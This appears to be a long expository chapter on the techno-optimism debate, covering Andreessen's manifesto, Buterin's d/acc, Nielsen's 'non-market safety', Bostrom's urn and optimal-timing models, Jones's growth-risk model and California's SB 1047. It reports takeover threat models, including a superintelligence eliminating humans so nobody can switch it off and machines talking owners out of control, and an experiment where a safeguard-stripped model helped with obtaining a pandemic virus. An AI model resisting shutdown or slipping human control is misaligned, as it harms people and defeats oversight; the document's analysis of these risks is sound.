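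Other technologists objected to the idea of having enemies at all. Gary Marcus, who calls himself a techno-optimist and has founded two AI companies, argued in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that optimists should work on the risks rather than treat the people who point them out as opponents. 404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man, since most of his critics like technology. An article in Fortune (2023) made the same complaint but found some truth in the manifesto, because a few prominent people saw no good use for generative AI.

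### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

The manifesto's most quoted claim is that any slowing of AI will kill people, and that it is "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them. Andreessen expects AI to reduce common causes of death such as car crashes and pandemics, so he reasons that people it could have saved would die during a delay.

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will lead to preventable deaths is plausible. It applies the argument against slow drug approval to a technology that might help with every disease. Calling those deaths murder is harder to defend. Murderers intend to kill, while most people who want to slow AI hope to save lives. If failing to prevent a death were enough, someone who bought another house instead of mosquito nets would be a murderer too. That standard could apply to Andreessen himself, who White reports had bought three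 houses in Malibu. He could answer that blocking a rescuer is worse than declining to be one, and many moral philosophers would agree. But that depends on what the rescuer is doing. A policeman is right to stop an ambulance from crossing an unsafe bridge if the bridge is likely enough to fall, even though the patient may die as a result.

Suppose that a year's delay would cost 5 million lives. If it also lowered the chance of an accident that would kill all 8 billion people, it would save lives on balance as long as it lowered that chance by more than

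5 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.06 percentage points.

More careful estimates include future generations, uncertain benefits and other factors, but even this simple one shows that Andreessen can't settle the question by counting only the deaths from delay. He has to argue either that the risk is close to zero, as he did with his category error argument, or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it. His opponents have to show that a pause would make people safer, because otherwise it would cause deaths without any benefit.

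### Hostile readings and TESCREAL

Karpf complained that Andreessen was repeating the optimism of the 1990s even though the industry had been given decades of money and freedom to prove it right. White similarly thinks Andreessen wants to return to the years when people admired founders without question and hardly anyone interfered with their profits.

Ezra Klein, in the *New York Times*, was more interested in the tone. He called the outlook "reactionary futurism", a belief that society used to be hard and has gone soft. The text partly supports this reading. Andreessen praises aggression and conquest, and he adapts a passage from the 1909 Futurist manifesto by Filippo Marinetti, who later helped write the manifesto of Italian Fascism. He names Marinetti as a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, along with Nick Land and Beff Jezos. This is good evidence of which thinkers Andreessen admires,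 but most of his economics comes from Adam Smith and Milton Friedman, and whether it is true doesn't depend on Marinetti.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, money and a hope of transforming humanity through technology, and that they grew out of early twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, accelerationists and people who fear extinction are closely related, since both expect AI to bring either paradise or ruin, and both distract attention from people AI harms now. Andreessen cheerfully put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

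The careers of Yudkowsky and Bostrom show that the groups do overlap in people. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing transhumanism, replied that the label portrays groups that often disagree as a conspiracy. Effective altruists and accelerationists, for example, want nearly opposite policies on AI. A theory's origins also don't show that it is false. Gebru and Torres have a better argument about engineering, which doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers test a product against a defined purpose, but a machine meant to do everything has none, so nobody can specify the tests that would show it to be safe. Gebru and Torres recommend building narrower systems instead. Their objection applies directly to Andreessen's praise of AI as a universal problem solver.

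### Scoring the writing of AI executives

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* tries to measure the outlook. Its author, Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge, identified 19 leading AI executives and investors and collected 32 essays, chapters and articles they published since 2017. He chose the seven people who had written most on the subject and took two texts from each, including both of Andreessen's.

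He labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a utopia, dismissing a concern or proposing a remedy other than technology. Each label has a weight, and a text's score is its pro-technology points per 1,000 words minus its critical points per 1,000 words. A 2,000-word essay with six sentences that treat technology as the main engine of progress (weight 2) and four that overrate efficiency (weight 1) would get 6 + 2 = 8 points per 1,000 words for them. If dismissing concerns added 2 points and criticism subtracted 5, the essay's score would be 5. He also measured balance, the smaller side's share of all points, which here is 5/15, or a third.

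Both of Andreessen's essays scored as extreme cases of one-sided enthusiasm. The executives' scores varied widely, and a 2023 speech by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, scored far in the other direction. In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged some risk and then explained it away, justified it or offered a solution. Only in the manifesto did Andreessen acknowledge none. Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text, though Pérez-Urbina warns that an author may simply have been writing for a different audience.

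The sample includes speeches and interviews only if they were published as articles, so it omits Elon Musk, who mostly posts and talks. The scores also depend heavily on one researcher's judgement of which label fits each sentence. A stronger objection in Andreessen's defence is that refuting a concern raises a text's pro-technology score even if the refutation is correct. An economist who used excellent data to show that a fear about jobs was groundless would score as more doctrinaire than one who shared the fear. The scores are therefore useful for comparing how one-sidedly people write, but readers still have to check each of Andreessen's arguments.

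## Speeding up defensive technology first

Andreessen mostly wrote about technology as a single force that people could speed up or slow down. Other optimists thought the order in which inventions arrive matters more than their overall speed. Nick Bostrom named this idea *differential technological development* in a 2002 paper on existential risks. It means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural disasters or other technologies.

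A calculation with invented numbers shows why the order of inventions matters. Suppose that in 2040 small groups become able to make a deadly new virus, and that a vaccine against all such viruses follows in 2050. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody releases the virus, the chance of a release before the vaccine arrives is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. Delaying both inventions by ten years leaves the chance at 18%. Bringing only the vaccine forward, to 2042, reduces it to about 4%.

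### Bostrom's urn

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since inventors have rarely checked beforehand how dangerous their inventions would be. People also can't uninvent something once they know how to make it.

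His main example is an easier atomic bomb. A real one needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But before physicists worked out the details, they couldn't have known a bomb would need such rare materials. If anyone could make one at home, and only one person in a million wanted to, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 bombers.

Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a condition in which states can't reliably stop people from secretly preparing an attack, no institution can make all states cooperate, and some people would use almost any weapon. Trial and error can't safely identify a technology this destructive, which Bostrom calls a "black ball", because it assumes that people recover from their errors.

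Nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls. The metaphor also misleads in one way, because a ball's colour depends on which balls people have already drawn. Nielsen points out that a germ can be deadly to one population and harmless to another that is immune to it, and that long-range missiles pose a different threat to a country that already has a shield against them. Differential technological development is an attempt to change a ball's colour before anyone draws it, but it fails against inventions that no defence could stop.

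For those, Bostrom described a much harsher remedy, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to monitor. This part had alarmed bayeslord, and many other technologists wanted an answer that did not give anyone so much power.

### Buterin on why AI is different

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer, created Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single owner controls it). He published *My techno-optimism* (2023) six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that the benefits of technology are enormous and that even a decade's delay would be very harmful. In his chart, life expectancy rises for a century except for dips during the two world wars.

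But he thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. London's air is much cleaner than it was during the Great Smog of 1952, and on visits to China he saw the air improve between 2014 and 2020. He concluded that one generation of technology often repairs the damage done by the last, but only because people decide it should. He credited public pressure, treaties and government money rather than a "techno-capital machine" running by itself. So he kept premise 1, qualified premise 2 by adding that new technology does good only if people choose what to develop, and rejected premise 4 altogether.

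He argues that most inventions are tools, whereas AI is a new type of mind that may overtake ours. He compares its arrival to the origin of life or to humans surpassing monkeys. Such events are so rare that the record of aeroplanes and printing presses is not much of a guide. He gives three reasons for worry.

One risk is extinction. Whatever a superintelligence wanted, it could usually achieve it more easily if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Humans use resources and could switch it off, so it might have a reason to eliminate them. Buterin admits that this argument is speculative and depends on several steps, but notes that it has survived over a decade of scrutiny.

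He also fears that humans would lose control to machines that treated them well. A person giving orders to a superintelligence would be like an eight-year-old who legally owned an adult slave. The adult could probably talk the child into signing a release. Competition would also weaken human control, because societies that let machines decide would outperform those that didn't. Nielsen (2023) offers chess as a partial counterexample in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, since computers play far better than any human and have not taken over the world championship. But the championship excludes computers, and a company that excluded them from its decisions might lose its customers to one that didn't.

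His third worry is permanent tyranny, which requires neither superintelligence nor misalignment. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, as they did when the Berlin Wall opened. If machines do the watching and fighting, a few people could rule a country without much help, and their opponents would have nowhere to regroup. This argument is easier to accept than the other two, because the builders are trying to make obedient machines. It is also a reason to be wary of any safety plan that puts all advanced AI under one authority.

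Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine versions of the poll, whichever body held the monopoly. Nielsen observes that people who follow the inventor of a decentralised currency network are likely to distrust central control.

### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to accelerate technologies that make it easier for people to protect themselves than for others to attack them, as long as they don't give more power to a central authority.

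His reasons are partly political. Mountains made Switzerland hard to invade, which helped its people govern themselves with little central power. Where attack is easy, people either live with constant danger or submit to a strong protector, who may never leave. Technology can do what mountains did for the Swiss. Buterin describes four kinds of defence:

- *Physical defence* includes local solar power and food production. In a serious nuclear war, most deaths would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from the explosions, so a village that can feed and power itself is much safer.
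- *Biological defence* protects people against disease, for example by filtering indoor air.
- *Cyber defence* protects computers and data. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can show a website that she is over 18 without revealing anything else about herself.
- *Information defence* helps people judge what they read. Community Notes, on the social network X, displays a correction to a post when users who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful.

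In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people wear a mask when they hear the beep and stay home if they test positive, and the disease dies out in two months.

The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that clean air halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice, and it prevents 80% of the infections they would pass on, the number falls to

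1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78.

After ten rounds of infection, 1,000 cases would shrink to about 80. Without the clean air, each case would infect an average of 1.56 people, and 1,000 cases would grow to about 85,000. Containing the outbreak would therefore require both filters and masks, but no police enforcement.

For superintelligence itself, Buterin suggests that developers build AI as a tool for people rather than as an independent agent, then connect it more and more closely to human minds, eventually through brain-computer interfaces. Humans would stay in charge by becoming part of the superintelligence. Nielsen doubts that this addresses the main danger, since an enhanced human with catastrophic power is no safer than a machine with it. Companies that could read from and write to people's brains would also have a new way to control those people.

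### Buterin's plans for a short timetable

AI safety researchers objected that clean air and secure software might take decades, while AGI might be only three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, someone would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin found this objection compelling. His 2023 essay offered little on slowing down beyond an appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

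In *d/acc* he therefore asked which rules he would support if the danger were high and close. He was wary of rules that fit only current technology. A California bill had covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a strong model for about $6 million. He also thought that militaries were the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and that governments would exempt their own from the rules.

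He preferred legal liability, making those who cause harm with AI pay for it. Users would be liable first, because they decide what to do with a system, and they would then demand products that followed their intentions. Since many users could never pay for a disaster, he wanted the companies that build and run the systems to be liable too. More unusually, he suggested holding the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable for some of the damage, which would give hospitals and power companies a reason to secure their computers.

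Liability works poorly against the largest harms, and nobody could enforce it after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a lock into industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, and the chips would run only if three major international bodies had each signed a permit that week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip in the world, so a government could not quietly exempt its army. He prefers this to a race in which America wins and then dictates limits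 to China. It would be a much stricter limit than the pacing that AI company heads proposed in 2026.

If computing power for AI tripled every year, a 90% cut would return the world to the level of about two years earlier, and a 99% cut to the level of about four years earlier. Buterin thinks a year of emergency work could be worth a hundred years of complacency, but that depends on people knowing what to do with the time. He accepts that both plans are stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

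His lock also concentrates power more than he acknowledges. If all three bodies must sign, any one of them could shut down every large AI data centre by refusing. That body could not use the machines itself, which makes this much less dangerous than a monopoly, but the threat to refuse would give it enormous influence.

### What markets undersupply

Buterin had not explained who would pay for this defence. Nielsen raised the problem within days and developed it in his 2024 essay on wise optimism. He asks when a society produces enough safety, and finds that markets do it well when a product quickly and visibly harms its buyers. For example, after the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, crashed several times, its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned from its faults.

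Markets are bad at preventing harm that is slow, hard to see or spread over many people who are not customers. Early refrigerators sometimes leaked ammonia and killed people, and the market fixed this when manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer for the owner. But chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer, and governments had to stop the damage.

Nielsen uses the term "non-market safety" for protection that companies have no short-term commercial reason to provide, and he thinks civilisation will provide too little of it for AI. One remedy is a tax on dangerous AI equal to the harm it does to others. He admits nobody knows how to set the rate. Even for carbon dioxide, whose effects scientists have studied for decades, official American estimates of the damage per tonne ranged from less than $10 under Trump's first administration to over $200 under Biden's.

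More controversially, Nielsen argues that work on alignment may make dangerous AI arrive sooner. A system that reliably does what customers want is easier to sell, and the sales pay for a more powerful successor. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, for example, makes the chatbots both better behaved and more useful. Meanwhile, knowledge of how to build such systems spreads, and somebody will eventually build one without the safeguards. Nielsen cites an experiment in which participants asked two versions of a language model for help obtaining a pandemic virus. The standard version usually refused, but the version with its safeguards removed gave some participants nearly all the key information. He adds that they might have found it elsewhere, but more slowly.

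Whether alignment work does net harm depends on what companies would do without it. If they would sell unreliable systems anyway, alignment makes those systems safer and does little to speed up the AI race. If customers would refuse unreliable systems, as they would refuse a car that didn't steer, then alignment helps make the race profitable. Nielsen argues persuasively that alignment has this commercial effect, but he does not measure it. Stopping alignment work also would not make a superintelligence safe if someone built it anyway. His argument is a better case for spending more on other kinds of safety than for spending less on alignment.

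He calls his position "coceleration", meaning that capabilities and safety should advance together, with safety always sufficient. He first wanted to slow everything down, but became more hopeful after eighteen months of study. Even so, he decided not to work for an AI company unless it made major sacrifices for non-market safety, and he doubted that any leading company did.

### Telling a defence from a weapon

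Critics object that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be defensive. Governments have described nuclear weapons as defensive, and chlorofluorocarbons began as a safety measure. Buterin concedes that some technologies are both defensive and offensive. He can reply that a funder needs only to do better than chance, and that many cases are clear, such as better ventilation, which has no obvious offensive use.

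Defensive work can also help attackers. Companies need a list of dangerous sequences to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that list could help someone make a weapon. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax defence for the US army, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Cryptography can't stop a trusted expert from misusing their knowledge, but Nielsen thinks it can reduce the risk from screening lists, because a screening service can compare encrypted orders with an encrypted list without revealing either.

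Defences also have to hold everywhere at once. Buterin expects a hostile AI to hack computers, create a plague or manipulate people, and he assigns a defence to each. If each defence had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. He has argued that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. This is sometimes true in war, but secure software would not protect people from a plague.

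Rivals may also ignore the preferred order. This is a serious objection to holding dangerous technologies back, and Buterin raises it himself, saying that whoever cheats on a general slowdown will get ahead. He allows that restraint can work for a time, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons. The objection is much weaker against building defences, because a country that filters its air is safer whatever its rivals do. So d/acc works best when a defence exists and people can install it without anyone else's agreement.

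Nielsen pointed out in his notes that speeding up defensive technology would not protect against the worst of Bostrom's "black balls", the recipes for ruin that no defence could stop. In his later essay he looks for a form of surveillance that could catch someone preparing a catastrophe without enabling tyranny, with cryptography and rival institutions limiting what those doing the surveillance could see. He calls this an idea of last resort and does not claim to know whether it is possible.

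### Money and projects

The start-up investor Entrepreneur First has since created def/acc, a programme for founders of defensive companies. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours promoted it to listeners of its interview with Buterin. A one-day summit at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (2024), where Buterin joined the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. In *d/acc* Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines and wider use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity documents, though people were working on both before the movement had a name.

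Buterin has spent years looking for ways to fund work that benefits everyone but has few paying customers. One is *quadratic funding*, in which a sponsor tops up small donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of the donations' square roots. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × √1)<sup>2</sup> = $10,000, the same as if one donor gave $10,000. In practice, the sponsor scales the payments down to fit its budget. Buterin acknowledges that the method can become a popularity contest, and that obscure software that everything else depends on gets little money. In a newer scheme, jurors compare two projects at a time, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others.

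d/acc was still short of money in April 2026. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) wrote that d/acc "Has a Funding Problem" and that it needed a map of the field and a way to check which projects actually reduce harm. Kevin Owocki works at Gitcoin, which runs quadratic funding rounds and would gain from more of them. But Nielsen's account of markets would predict the same problem, since people who never catch a disease don't know which air filter protected them.

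## How much risk faster progress is worth

Buterin was willing to cut the world's computing power for a year or two to make superintelligence safer, while Andreessen claimed that any such delay kills people. Choosing between them requires comparing the deaths that waiting would cause with the deaths it might prevent. Philosophers and economists began trying to make that comparison long before either man wrote.

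### Lives lost per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what humanity loses by taking longer to spread into space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He estimated that each could power computers doing 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup>. The supercluster could therefore support

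10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once.

If each life lasts a century, every second of delay costs about 10<sup>29</sup> possible lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation would be a person, he gives a lower estimate based on 10 billion biological humans around each star. The loss is then over ten trillion possible lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and humanity would lose all of that time if it went extinct. If civilisation could use the stars for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time.

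The number of stars hardly affects this conclusion, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction equally. But the conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist as fully as people who already do, and on delay making extinction less likely. If humanity waited for safer AI and destroyed itself with an engineered plague in the meantime, the delay would have been a disaster by the same measure.

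Bostrom saw that the answer is different for someone who cares only about people alive today. Those people will die of old age unless technology advances quickly enough to save them, so someone with this view has to balance speed against safety.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones took up the question in "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Jones asks how many years society should keep using AI.

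The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption compared with staying alive. Jones starts with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Judging by what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the value of a year of life is then

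*u* = 6 + ln *c*.

After *T* years of growth, *u* has risen to 6 + 0.1*T*. One more year would add 0.1 but carry a 1% chance of losing everything. Society should therefore stop when 1% of *u* equals 0.1, which happens when *u* reaches 10, after 40 years. By then people are about 55 times as rich, and the chance that humanity has died out is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about a third.

Few people would knowingly accept that bargain, which is a reason to doubt logarithmic utility. The result is also sensitive to the assumed risk. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss from the first year of AI would be 2% of 6, or 0.12, and the gain only 0.1, so society should never start. Starting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%.

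Extra money may also lose its value faster than a logarithm implies. A common alternative is *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, which also gives a value of 6 today but can never exceed 7. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%. Even infinite wealth would not justify a single gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because it would raise *u* only from 6 to 7.

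Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because people value them even when they already have all the goods they want. If AI brought unlimited wealth and also doubled everyone's remaining years, the total value of those years would rise from 6 to 14 in the same units, and the largest acceptable risk would rise from 14% to 57%. The case for taking a large risk with AI therefore must rest mainly on medicine rather than income.

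### Growth as a way out of danger

In Jones's model, growth makes people richer but not safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that it can do both, and later developed the idea with the economist Philip Trammell in "Existential Risk and Growth". As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing such a catastrophe. Faster growth could get humanity through this period sooner.

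Suppose the dangerous period would last 60 years at the present rate of growth, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is 1 − 0.995<sup>60</sup>, or 26%. If growth were twice as fast and the period lasted only 30 years, the total would be 14%.

This works for dangers that persist for as long as humanity stays at a certain stage, such as the risk of nuclear war, but not for dangers that come from taking a particular step. If building superintelligence carries a 10% risk whenever people do it, building it sooner doesn't reduce that risk, and increases it if safety research needs time. The model also assumes that societies turn their wealth into protection. Nielsen argues that markets supply too little safety, which is a reason to doubt that societies will do this without government action.

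In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger from AI against other threats to humanity. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer but exposes humanity to the other threats for longer. He was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and he found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher one.

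### Superintelligence as surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk faster progress is worth to people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play goes home safe.

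He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that it will cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years, on average. If *p* is the chance that a launch kills everybody, launching now beats never launching when

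(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97%.

That figure depends mostly on comparing the launch of superintelligence with never building it. If people never build it, everyone now alive will die within about a century, so even a 4% chance of living 1,400 years gives them more years on average. But a patient who would rather have an operation than go without it may still want to wait a month for a better surgeon. Similarly, delaying the launch by a year adds only one year's risk of dying before it happens, and people still get superintelligence.

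Let *m* be the share of people who die in a year, and *d* the amount by which a year's work would reduce *p*. If the launch happens now, a person's chance of reaching the new era is 1 − *p*. If it happens next year, she must first survive the year and then survive a safer launch, so her chance is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting is better when

(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives *d*/(1 − *p*) > *m*/(1 − *m*). Since *m* is small, this is very nearly

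*d*/(1 − *p*) > *m*.

The year she lives while waiting has some value too, but it is tiny beside 1,400 years.

Suppose *p* is 50% and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, so *d* is five percentage points. Then *d*/(1 − *p*) is 10%. In Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die each year, so waiting is clearly better, although launching immediately would still be better than never launching. The best delay in his full model is 9.4 years, which raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910 and reduces the risk at launch to 19%.

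The table gives his best delays for several combinations of starting risk and safety progress. Progress of 10% a year means that the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Starting risk | 1% progress a year | 10% progress a year | 50% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 6.8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
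| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay is longest when progress is moderate, because waiting brings little benefit when progress is very slow, and researchers finish most of the work quickly when it is very fast. A reader who recalculated Bostrom's original table found one mistake. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay is about 31 years, not the 14.3 years Bostrom printed.

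### How the assumptions affect the delay

The model's yearly death rate is too high for the near future. A population with 40 years left on average would lose 2.5% of its members a year if people died at the same rate at every age. But most people are young enough to be in little danger for decades. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population.

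With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, using an annual death rate of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, much of the apparent urgency in this case comes from a simplification.

The death rate also differs from person to person. With *p* at 20%, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying this year should want to wait only if the delay reduces *p* by at least about five percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and suggests that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick are more likely to die waiting.

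He then supposes that people care 3% less about each successive year. Centuries of extra life lose most of their value, and the best delay in the 20% case rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. Allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives raises it to about a year.

That last adjustment is mild. Bostrom bases its strength on studies in health economics, but it implies that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the (discounted) value of the life ahead. Many healthy people would surely refuse. Jones's results show how much a stronger aversion to risk could matter.

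In a more elaborate version of the model, researchers reduce risk faster once they have a finished system to study. Bostrom supposes that risk falls at 70% a year for about the first four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. He concludes that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would otherwise take five years and the starting risk is 20%, the best course in his model is to build it at once, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years.

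Pausing late is sensible, because people can learn more from testing a real system than from imagining one. But Bostrom's assumptions largely determine how long the pause lasts. Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when his assumed bursts of progress end. A late pause also requires someone to be able to stop at the most valuable moment, with competitors close behind. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart.

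He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of killing everyone. A system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but a series of results is more informative. The best plan is then for developers to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly.

### Critics of the 2026 paper

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading of Bostrom is fair to the advice about reaching AGI quickly, but it leaves out the long delays that the simpler model recommends when risk is high. Bostrom also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving research into secret military programmes or becoming a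 permanent ban.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He said they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that love for children favours delay, while love for ageing parents favours speed. He had reserved the wish for humanity's survival for a separate analysis.

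Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. If a medieval alchemist had offered everyone alive a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of immediate extinction, they should have accepted according to the simple calculation. If they had, probably nobody would be here now. This is a strong objection to using the calculation to decide what society should do. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse it as a complete moral view, only as one component that deserves some weight. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia.

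Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets *p* stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. This makes a 97% chance that everyone dies equivalent, in the model, to the certain death of 97% of people. In the second case some 240 million survivors could rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think it less bad. Yet hardly anyone would choose even that, killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure describes life expectancy and doesn't mean that the risk is acceptable.

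The model also assumes that everybody gets the cure for ageing. If only one person in a hundred did, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never would fall from 97% to about 25%. Other readers complained that Bostrom gave too little attention to extending life without superintelligence. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

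### Measured inputs and guesses

Only one of the three quantities in the break-even rule, *m*, comes from counting. Surveys of experts provide only opinions about *p*. The 10% growth rate, the 1% yearly extinction risk and the 1,400-year lifespan are assumptions. Economists have estimated how people value small risks of death, but nobody knows whether those estimates apply to a risk to the whole species.

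People argue most about the risk, *p*, but the decision to wait depends more directly on *d*, the amount by which waiting would reduce that risk. When *p* rises from 5% to 20%, the reduction needed to justify a year's delay falls only from about 0.7 to 0.6 percentage points. *p* matters mainly because it limits *d*, since a delay can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the risk below about 0.75% can therefore consistently argue that even a one-year delay would be bad for people now alive. A pause could even increase the risk, making *d* negative, if it let chips and algorithms improve until a sudden jump in capability became possible.

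Counting future generations changes the rule in one place. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, because other people are born, so *m* gives way to *x*, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future. Waiting then reduces the total risk of extinction when

*d*/(1 − *p*) > *x*.

Nobody has measured *x* either, but most people would put it far below 0.75%. If AI again starts with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years when *x* is 0.1% and about 8 years when *x* is 1%.

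Giving future generations less than full weight can still lead to a similar answer. The reader who found the mistake in Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 20% case, the delay would grow from 8 months to 11 years, and their remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008.

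## Acceleration as American government policy, 2024 to mid-2026

Calculations like these had little influence on American politics. Politicians argued about narrower matters, such as whether a company should have to test a very expensive model before releasing it. By 2025 people who shared much of Thierer's and Andreessen's outlook were shaping federal policy, but a year later the same administration forced an AI company to switch off its best models.

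### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and their makers would have had to run safety tests (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). They would also have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

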